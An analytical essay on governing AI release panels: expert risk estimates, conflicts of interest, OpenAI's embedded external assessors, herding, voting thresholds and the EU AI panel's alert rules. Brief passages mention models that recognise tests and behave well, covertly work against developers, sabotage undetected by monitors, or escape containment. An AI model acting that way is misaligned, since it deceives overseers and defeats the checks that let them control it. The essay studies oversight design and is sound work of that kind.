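*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest Delphi studies of AI risk. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated the severity only of those they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the following five years.

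If organisations took no further measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Dangerous AI capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to 12%.

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This interval shows how precisely they measured the experts' average estimate, not how widely the individual estimates ranged. If 100 experts were evenly split between 3% and 40%, their average would also be 21.5%, with an interval of about 18% to 25%, even though no expert's estimate fell inside it. Given the published interval and the number of raters, the standard deviation of the individual answers was probably between 14 and 31 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues report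 that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

"Catastrophic" also covers events as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses and a worldwide collapse of democracy, so 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of a far worse event, roughly 800 million deaths, by 2030.

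The experts specialise in AI risk and don't have proven forecasting records. Those who volunteered may also worry about AI more than their colleagues, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. The estimates can help a panel decide which risks to examine, but they cover the whole world over five years, so the panel can't use them as the risk of releasing one model.

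Reporting the median rather than the mean can change the impression a set of estimates gives. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, while the mean was 16.2%.

Experts can help a release panel more if it asks them how much a particular ability would change the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about epidemics caused by people. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance per year of one that killed 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A panel could check whether a new model has those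 abilities, but it should not attribute the whole fivefold increase to that model, because other models might have the same abilities by then.

### Can anyone test these judgements?

Cooke's method needs questions whose answers are known, and there are no good ones for AI catastrophes. There is no list of past cases to draw on, and very small probabilities are hard to check. By the rule of three, even 300 releases without a catastrophe would only put the risk per release below about 1%, which is not low enough to confirm an expert's estimate of 0.1%. If the panel has underestimated the risk, a catastrophe might also happen before there have been 300 releases.

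The usual substitute is a question about something that will happen sooner. Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work, and forecasters predicted the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a good reason to include a few proven forecasters in the estimating, even if they know less biology.

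The forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Nobody can yet check this inference from trial results to outbreak risk, and someone who predicts trial results well may be bad at it.

Questions about AI progress are easier to settle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. One question like this isn't enough to tell who is well calibrated, because events with a 30% chance do happen. An expert who is good at judging what AI can do may also still misjudge how much harm would follow.

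A developer could build a better record of panel members' accuracy from its own tests. Before each evaluation, members would privately predict the results, such as how often outside testers will get past the safeguards or how many incidents the monitors will flag in the first month of internal use. After several releases, the chair would have dozens of predictions to score, enough to identify members whose ranges are regularly too narrow and to show them their record before they estimate anything more serious. These scores would not justify giving one member 99% of the weight when the panel combines estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

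## Who sits on the panel and how they confer

Two reasons to put someone on a panel are a record of accurate predictions and independence from the developer. Few people in AI have both, because those who know a model best usually work for or receive money from the company that built it.

The FDA's drug committees provide the best evidence on how financial ties affect expert votes. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared the declared interests of 1,379 committee members with the almost 16,000 votes they cast at about 380 meetings over 15 years.

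Members tied only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, about 69% of those tied only to its maker would support it. Members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had about five times the odds of members without ties, or 88% support in the same example. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors were no more favourable than members without ties.

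Someone who advises five companies has less to lose by disappointing one of them, which may explain the difference. Companies may also compete to hire the most respected experts, who have reputations to protect. The votes do not show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may hire people who already like its drug.

Other researchers found weaker effects. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that researchers at Public Citizen, a consumer group, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and concluded that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes.

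Financial ties can decide a close vote even if their average effect is small. In February 2005, an FDA committee of 32 members considered whether two painkillers linked to heart attacks, Pfizer's Bextra and Merck's Vioxx, should be on the market. It supported Bextra by 17 to 13 and Vioxx by 17 to 15. Ten members had financial ties to drug companies, mostly to Pfizer (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*). The *New York Times* calculated that without those ten, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. That April, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra despite the committee's support for it.

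An expert can be tied to a company by sharing its interests or by depending on its goodwill, a distinction Urfalino and Costa borrow from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. An expert who owns shares in the company gains from approval whether or not anyone knows how they voted. An expert who hopes for future contracts risks losing them only if the company learns how they voted, so a secret ballot would protect them. AI employees who own company stock share the company's interests. Outside evaluators can depend on its goodwill even if they take no money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both.

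Excluding everyone with a tie would exclude much of the expertise, a problem *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises about FDA committees. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which analysed transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings, found that discussions were more varied in content when members had larger declared conflicts of interest, perhaps because the FDA makes exceptions for people with rare knowledge. The problem is worse in AI because hardly anyone outside a developer has worked with its unreleased model, whereas many doctors outside a drug company know the disease well.

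The FDA partly solves this problem by including an industry representative on its drug committees who can join the discussion but cannot vote. Similarly, the engineers who built an AI model could present evidence and answer the panel's questions without voting on the release. Among outside experts, the panel could prefer those with ties to several developers over those tied to one. This preference may work less well than it does for drugs, because approving one drug does little for its maker's competitors, while every AI developer may benefit if a panel accepts weak evidence and sets a precedent.

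Rules on financial conflicts of interest cannot make a panel independent if someone chooses its members for their views. OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's Safety Advisory Group, and in 2025 the US health secretary replaced every member of a vaccine committee.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

Outside assessors can learn about a model without becoming the developer's employees, if the developer lets them see enough. They also need to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

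In September 2026, after details of that breach came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations. The table summarises their projects from the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's descriptions, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

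| Assessor | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a public report |
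| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some published findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many records of past training and test runs, and safety case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

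OpenAI's protocol for the pilot includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for conflicts of interest. At the FDA, the agency rather than the drug company screens committee members. Screening by OpenAI makes sense for security, but it also lets the company turn away a critic.

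Goodfire's independence is more open to question. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to please that company. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but Mowshowitz still thinks its project looks much like contract work.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee if necessary. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. The public will see less, because OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company.

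Apollo has similar publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

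These terms are better than earlier ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as the report disclosed (METR, 2026). But it will be hard to distinguish confidential findings from unfavourable ones. Suppose Apollo discovered a kind of sabotage that OpenAI's monitors always miss. OpenAI could reasonably ask Apollo to remove the details because they would help an attacker, but readers would then have to take Apollo's conclusion on trust. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that principles OpenAI published in September would also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish. This is sensible for security flaws, but the public may learn of a problem only after the release.

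Critics say the pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knows that a test was badly flawed might therefore keep quiet.

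OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said they had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. There is a reasonable case for starting small, since outsiders with full access could leak valuable secrets. But the critics are right about the promise, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

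EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion. When the developer has the burden of proof and its access restrictions prevent an assessor from answering a question, a release panel should count the uncertainty against release.

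The assessors' announced terms do not give them a vote on any release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. To address this, a panel could require the assessors' full report before it votes and question them in person.

### Facts that only one member knows

A panel with the right experts can still overlook facts that its members know. Suppose five members have all read that a model passed three safety tests. Each also knows a different worrying fact that the others don't, such as that some test questions were in the training data, or that a monitor failed for part of a trial. Each member sees three reassuring facts and one worrying one, and leans towards "go". Together they know three reassuring facts and five worrying ones, which might be enough for a "no-go". Psychologists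 call this a hidden profile, because members can see the best answer only when they combine what they know.

Garold Stasser and William Titus created this situation in an experiment for *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while each of the others had four of each. In some groups, every member received all the information about the candidates. In the other groups, Stasser and Titus divided A's good points so that each member saw only two, while everyone saw all of A's bad points. The members could have recovered the missing information by talking.

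When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose A. When members had to combine their information, only about 18% did. Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences members already had.

Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member of a nine-person panel has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all nine know has a 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%, chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Another part is social. When someone mentions a fact that others know, the others can confirm it, and everyone looks competent. Someone with a new fact has to explain it to people who can't vouch for it.

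The effect has held up across many studies. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 of them in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. But the experimenters designed these tasks so that the unshared facts would overturn the conclusion the shared facts suggested. On a real panel, most facts known to only one person probably support what the others already think, so the experiments don't show how often a panel would choose wrongly.

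*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that discussions in the FDA meetings were more varied when committee members came from more professions or had served together before. This favours a standing panel with a few temporary specialists over a new group for each model. The chair can also make each member openly responsible for an area, as NASA does in its readiness reviews, so that the others know whom to ask.

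### Voting in turn

How a panel votes can affect both the result and the discussion before it. Suppose nine members each have a 70% chance of judging a release correctly, and "go" and "no-go" seem equally likely to be right at the start. They vote in turn, and the first two say "go". The third privately favours "no-go", but with two judgements for "go" and one against, the third should put the chance that "go" is right at 70% and vote for it. The fourth learns nothing from this vote, because the third would have said "go" in any case, so the fourth and everyone after that face the same choice as the third.

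Economists call this herding. In the example, all nine members vote for the wrong answer whenever the first two are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. If they voted simultaneously and independently, all nine would be wrong about once in 50,000 votes. The majority would be wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 16% when members vote in turn and follow their own judgement whenever the evidence is balanced. When members vote in turn, a unanimous result may therefore contain little more information than the first two votes.

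Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA committees voted aloud one after another, explaining their votes as they went. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, at first mostly by show of hands and later by machine, partly because it worried that early votes could create "momentum".

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how much herding there had been. In their model, some members rely only on their own assessment and others also use the earlier votes. Simultaneous voting removes the earlier votes, so comparing the two methods can show how many members had been using them. They estimated that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, or roughly one vote per question on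 a committee of eleven. The share of herd votes is much lower than the share of members willing to herd because earlier votes often agree with a member's own view or are too divided to change it.

Urfalino and Costa put less weight on conformity. They examined 38 votes by six committees between January 2005 and July 2007, before the change, and found that 17 were unanimous. Many of the others had strong majorities and few were closely divided, so they concluded that most of the unanimity came from experts independently reaching the same view. This is plausible, but the pattern does not rule out herding, which can also turn a modest majority into a strong one.

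The later study, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, suggests that simultaneous voting also improved the discussion. It covered 1,091 voting questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. After the change to simultaneous voting, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to an estimated 32% after allowing for differences between meetings. Statistical analysis of the transcripts showed that members discussed a wider range of subjects, which accounted for just over half of the estimated fall in unanimity. Members also asked one another more questions and shared speaking time more evenly.

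The proposed explanation is that a member who votes late can learn from the earlier votes without asking anything. When everyone votes at once, members have to use the discussion to find out what the others know. If so, simultaneous voting would help against hidden profiles as well as herding. But the measure of variety tracks how widely the words in a transcript differ in meaning, and a committee can talk about many subjects without learning anything useful.

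The committees' recommendations may also have improved. Among new drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% from before the change were later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% from after it. These were only six and five drugs, and the difference was not statistically significant in the full analysis. The evidence on warnings is stronger. Among drugs that the FDA approved without its most serious safety warning, 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so stricter rejection does not explain the improvement.

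All committees switched at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The FDA also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The results held when the analysis covered only the three years on either side of the change, so a slow trend is a less likely explanation. The study could measure only false goes, because rejected drugs have no safety record.

Members can influence one another before a vote even when they vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* studied an FDA committee on heart devices from 1997 to 2005, where seating determined the order in which members spoke. Those who spoke later were more often in the minority, even in meetings with simultaneous votes. If members were simply herding, later speakers would be more likely to join the majority. The first speakers may set the terms of the discussion and win over undecided members.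 Whatever the cause, the chair should vary who speaks first.

### Writing before talking

These findings support a procedure with four steps.

1. Each member reads the evidence and privately writes a provisional judgement, the reasons for it and any relevant fact that others may not know.
2. The chair circulates the reasons and facts, but not who would vote "go".
3. The panel discusses them, starting with facts that only one member raised.
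4. All members answer every voting question at the same time and then explain their votes.

The chair withholds the provisional verdicts because they could act like early votes. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010) that people who first learned other group members' preferences paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse choices. Numerical risk estimates are a partial exception, which the chair can share anonymously, as in the Delphi method.

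If the panel votes on both the release and the grounds for it, members should complete the whole ballot before anyone sees a result. Otherwise members can infer from the first result how their colleagues are likely to answer the second question, and herding can return.

If each of nine members needs half a day to write a judgement, the panel uses four and a half working days of expert time before its first meeting. That is reasonable for a major release but excessive for a small update, for which the panel might ask only for the facts and reasons.

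Writing down a verdict can also make people defend it. Tobias Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that even after people received all the information in a hidden profile, many stuck with their first choice, partly because they judged the facts supporting it to be more important. It may help to ask members what would change their minds. It may also help to ask for a probability, which is easier to adjust than a "yes".

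Simultaneous voting also prevents members from deferring to a specialist's vote. A lawyer on the panel might sensibly follow the virologist on a question about pathogens, but can't do so unless the virologist has already explained the answer. The chair should therefore ask the relevant specialist to explain the evidence during the discussion, and a member who still can't judge it should abstain.

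More disagreement may also weaken the panel's influence. The FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations but 82% of majority ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. Much of this gap probably arises because committees agree on the easier cases. Still, an executive who wants to release a model will find it easier to overrule a 7–2 vote than a 9–0 vote, even if the seven decided independently and most of the nine followed the first two speakers.

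## Voting rules

A voting rule fixes how many "go" votes a release needs and what happens when it gets fewer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such rule, so its chair decides whether a release has enough support. A panel that adopts one has to choose between a simple majority, a supermajority (a required share above one half) and a rule that lets a single member block the release.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

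The oldest mathematical argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the first and simplest of its kind, covers a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that one option is correct, that each member has the same probability p of voting for it, and that members vote independently. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

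P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k members vote correctly. With nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the terms for five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are about 17%, 27%, 27%, 16% and 4%. They add up to about 90%, so the panel does much better than any one member. The majority would be right 78% of the time with three such members and 98% of the time with 25. As long as p is above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% as the group grows.

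Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding members to a panel makes its majority vote less accurate when each member is right less than half the time. If each of nine members is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time.

The theorem also treats both kinds of mistake alike. A release panel can't do that if wrongly approving a model does a thousand times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, and its members may be better at recognising safe models than dangerous ones.

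### Separating the two errors

Suppose each of nine members votes "go" on a dangerous model with probability 0.3 and on a safe model with probability 0.8, again independently. The table shows how often the panel would approve each kind of model.

| "Go" votes required | Dangerous model approved (false go) | Safe model approved (correct go) |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 9.9% | 98% |
| Six of nine | 2.5% | 91% |
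| Seven of nine | 0.43% | 74% |
| Eight of nine | 0.04% | 44% |
| Nine of nine | 0.002% | 13% |

Requiring seven votes instead of five makes false goes about 23 times rarer, but the panel also rejects a quarter of safe models. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false goes, but only because the panel blocks almost every model.

The best rule depends on the stakes and on how common dangerous models are. If 1% of the models that reach the panel are dangerous and the loss from releasing one is a thousand times the benefit of releasing a safe one, seven of nine gives the best average result. If the share falls to 0.1%, six of nine is slightly better. If the share stays at 1% but the loss is only ten times the benefit, a simple majority is best. A developer could therefore reasonably use different rules for a minor update and for a much more capable model, if it chooses them before anyone knows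 how the members are likely to vote.

In this example, a five-to-four vote for release is slight evidence that the model is dangerous, so a chair would be wrong to report it as support for release. Exactly five members vote "go" on 7.4% of dangerous models and 6.6% of safe ones. Members approve safe models so readily that four refusals are less likely when the model is safe than when it is dangerous.

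All of this depends on how accurately the members judge models, which nobody knows precisely. If each member were no better than a coin toss at recognising dangerous models, a nine-member panel would approve half of those models by simple majority and about 9% if approval required seven votes.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Members of a release panel mostly read the same reports. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evidence about a dangerous model misleads all nine into voting "go", perhaps because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. Otherwise they vote as before. With seven votes required, the chance of a false go rises from 0.43% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0043, or about 10.4%.

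Raising the approval threshold hardly helps. Unanimity still gives a false go 10.0% of the time, and it approves 13% of safe models instead of 74%. A larger panel would not help either, because the shared error keeps the false-go rate at or above 10% at any size. If 1% of models are dangerous and the loss is a thousand times the benefit, every option in the table now does worse on average than refusing every model. No voting threshold can correct an error that all members share, so the panel would gain more from a second evaluator who uses different tests.

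Philosophers have made a related objection to the theorem itself. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of the theorem's main assumptions, competence and independence, at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a paper also titled *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are in tension and criticise the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

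Members of a release panel might well be right 70% of the time across all the models they will review, but a misleading report makes them wrong together, so their votes are not independent. For one model and one report, their remaining errors may be independent. But if that report is misleading, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails.

The possibility of a shared error also makes a unanimous "go" vote very weak evidence of safety. In the example, all nine members now vote "go" on 10% of dangerous models and 13% of safe ones. But an eight-to-one vote for release is about 800 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, because the single "no-go" shows that the shared error did not occur.

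*When Consensus Acquits* considers courts whose judges may have been captured, for example through bribery. It argues that honest and captured courts are hardest to tell apart when the judges all agree. Its historical example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict.

An AI panel should not adopt the Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions, since supporters of a release could get around it by having one of them vote "no-go". Strong evidence that a model is safe would also produce unanimous votes. And a blind spot may mislead most members but not all of them. If each of nine members independently had a 90% chance of voting "go" because of a blind spot, eight-to-one votes would be as common as unanimous ones. Still, when all nine vote "go" on tests from a single source, the chair has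 good reason to ask for evidence from another source before the release.

### Strategic voting

Members might also vote against their own judgement without any pressure to do so. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained why in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). They modelled a jury that must be unanimous to convict, and found that it may convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority. Similarly, requiring nine "go" votes on a release panel could produce more false goes than requiring fewer.

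On a nine-member panel that must be unanimous to deploy, a member's vote changes the result only when the other eight all vote "go". A member with doubts should therefore estimate the danger on the assumption that they do. If 1% of models are dangerous and the other eight vote honestly, their votes together with the member's own doubt put the chance of danger at about 0.0014%. This is far below the 0.1% that the decision rule allows when the loss is a thousand times the benefit, so by this reasoning the doubter should vote "go".

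If every member with doubts voted "go", the eight "go" votes would contain no information, and doubts would count again. In the model's equilibrium, where no member could do better by voting differently, a member with doubts therefore votes "go" about 37% of the time. The table compares the results.

| Rule | False go | Correct go |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of nine, honest votes | 0.002% | 13% |
| Nine of nine, strategic votes | 0.54% | 30% |
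| Seven of nine, honest or strategic votes | 0.43% | 74% |

With strategic members, unanimity lets through more dangerous models and blocks more safe ones than seven of nine does. Under seven of nine, a member's vote matters only when the others split six "go" to two "no-go". A seventh "go" then lowers the chance of danger to about 0.013%, while a third "no-go" leaves it at about 0.12%. The 0.1% threshold lies between these figures, so each member does best by voting honestly.

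The result depends on strong assumptions: the members all want the same thing, know how accurate their colleagues are, and vote without talking to one another first, and there is no possibility of a retrial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Peter Coughlan, 2000) objects that real juries deliberate and that a split usually leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and shows that unanimity can perform well under these conditions. Release panels can also discuss the evidence and ask for more of it, so Coughlan's version is probably closer to their situation. A member with doubts can explain them to the other eight and doesn't have to guess what they know.

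Experiments support part of the theory. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted. But groups of six made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than groups of three, although the theory predicted more.

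In theory, the odd results for unanimity should also hold when people vote in turn, but a later paper, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, reports that people behaved significantly differently in simultaneous and sequential votes. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015), participants still voted strategically when they were given no figures for how reliable their information was. This matters here because no one can tell panel members how often their colleagues are right.

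Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether a unanimity rule makes people talk more. According to *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen thought that it encouraged discussion less than many had supposed. Yet in at least one laboratory experiment, people were more truthful and made better choices under unanimity than under majority rule, apparently because majority rule let them leave the work to others.

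These experiments tested volunteers on simple tasks, so they can't show how often a virologist or security specialist would vote this way. A panel can check its own records for this pattern if members write down a private judgement before the discussion. If members often write "no-go", hear no new facts and then vote "go", the voting rule may be part of the reason.

### Rules that existing panels use

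Existing bodies use very different rules, partly because they decide different things.

| Body | What a proposal needs | If it falls short | Who can act against the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | No fixed majority | The vote still goes to the FDA | The FDA |
| European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee | Consensus, or more than half of all eligible members | The opinion counts as negative | The European Commission, which takes the final decision |
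| IPCC approval of a summary | No formal objection | The differing views are explained and, on request, recorded | Nobody can change an approved summary at the final acceptance stage |
| NASA's last poll before a commercially provided launch | "Go" from every party polled | The countdown cannot enter its final phase | Nobody, until every party says "go" |
| EU scientific panel on AI, issuing an alert | More than half of all members | No alert | The EU's AI Office, which can close an alert |

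An FDA committee has no pass mark because its vote is largely a way to draw out members' thinking, as the FDA's Peter Stein put it in Gingery's *Adcomm Reform* (2024). The FDA can therefore treat a 17-to-13 vote differently from a 29-to-1 vote, although both are majorities. It is also free to decide afterwards how much support was enough. Dropping the vote altogether also has limits, according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate*, which discusses an FDA meeting on opioids.

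The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, leaves less room for interpretation. Its human medicines committee has one voting member for each of the 27 EU countries and may add up to five experts. Under the agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), the committee seeks consensus, and its chair decides when a vote is necessary. A favourable opinion then needs votes from more than half of all eligible members, counting those who do not attend. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) gives this threshold as 17 members. If only the minimum of 22 of the 32 members take part, in person or by proxy, 17 votes are 77% of those cast.

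Members must vote for or against unless a conflict of interest prevents it, so they can't avoid the question by abstaining. A tied vote results in a negative opinion, which places the burden of proof on the drug company.

That default may reverse once a drug is on the market. The same rule covers proposals to suspend or withdraw a drug, and its natural reading is that a committee does not recommend withdrawal unless a majority supports it. If an AI panel copied this wording, a majority with doubts about a new model could block its release, but an evenly split panel could not recall the same model a month later. A panel should decide separately what happens when it is divided over a model already in use.

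At the IPCC, consensus gives each government something close to a veto, but a delegate has to object openly to use it. Unanimity is stricter because each member has to vote "go", aloud or on a ballot. On a release panel, the difference would matter most for an unsure member, whose silence would help the release under consensus but block it under unanimity.

### The EU panel's bar for raising an alarm

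The EU's scientific panel supports enforcement of the AI Act but does not approve releases. The European Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The office can then demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer.

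The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 out of 60, to issue an alert. A request for information from a developer needs only one third, or 20, and three members can ask for a hearing to gather evidence from stakeholders. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert or request, though it can ask for more material first. It may refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, and it closes an alert if it decides not to act.

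It makes sense to require fewer votes to raise a question than to make an accusation, but a majority is still a high bar for a warning that leads only to a two-week assessment. If each of the 60 members had an independent 45% chance of recognising a danger, the panel would reach a majority of 31 votes about 18% of the time and 20 votes about 97% of the time.

The members specialise in different subjects, so six who understood a biological risk would need to persuade 25 colleagues who knew less about it. The Commission justified requiring a majority by pointing to the consequences an alert could have for the developer. A majority also makes an alert harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few activists, though the AI Office could judge for itself whether it was.

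How the panel counts members who don't reply will strongly affect whether alerts pass. The regulation requires the panel to adopt voting rules that include a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Without this procedure, if 20 members don't reply, an alert needs votes from 31 of the other 40.

The panel has had little time to test any of this, as it first met in person on 23 November 2026. By then it had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

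### When one member should be able to stop a release

Unlike jurors, who all judge the same question, each participant in NASA's final launch poll speaks for a particular part of the operation. If the person responsible for the fuel system reports a leak, eight "go" votes from people responsible for other systems are no evidence that the tank is sound.

Suppose nine specialists each check a different area of an AI release. Each notices 90% of the serious flaws in their own area and wrongly raises an alarm 2% of the time. If a model has one serious flaw, eight of the nine have no reason to object, so under majority rule the panel would approve it almost every time. If any specialist could block the release, the panel would approve the flawed model less than 9% of the time. But it would also block about 17% of models with no flaw, until someone showed that the alarm was false.

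A veto therefore suits a factual question that one member is best placed to answer, such as whether the company has secured the model's weights (the files that contain the model) against theft. It is less suited to a general judgement, such as whether the benefits justify the risk. When all nine members have read the same evidence on that question, the release authority learns much less from one refusal than from three.

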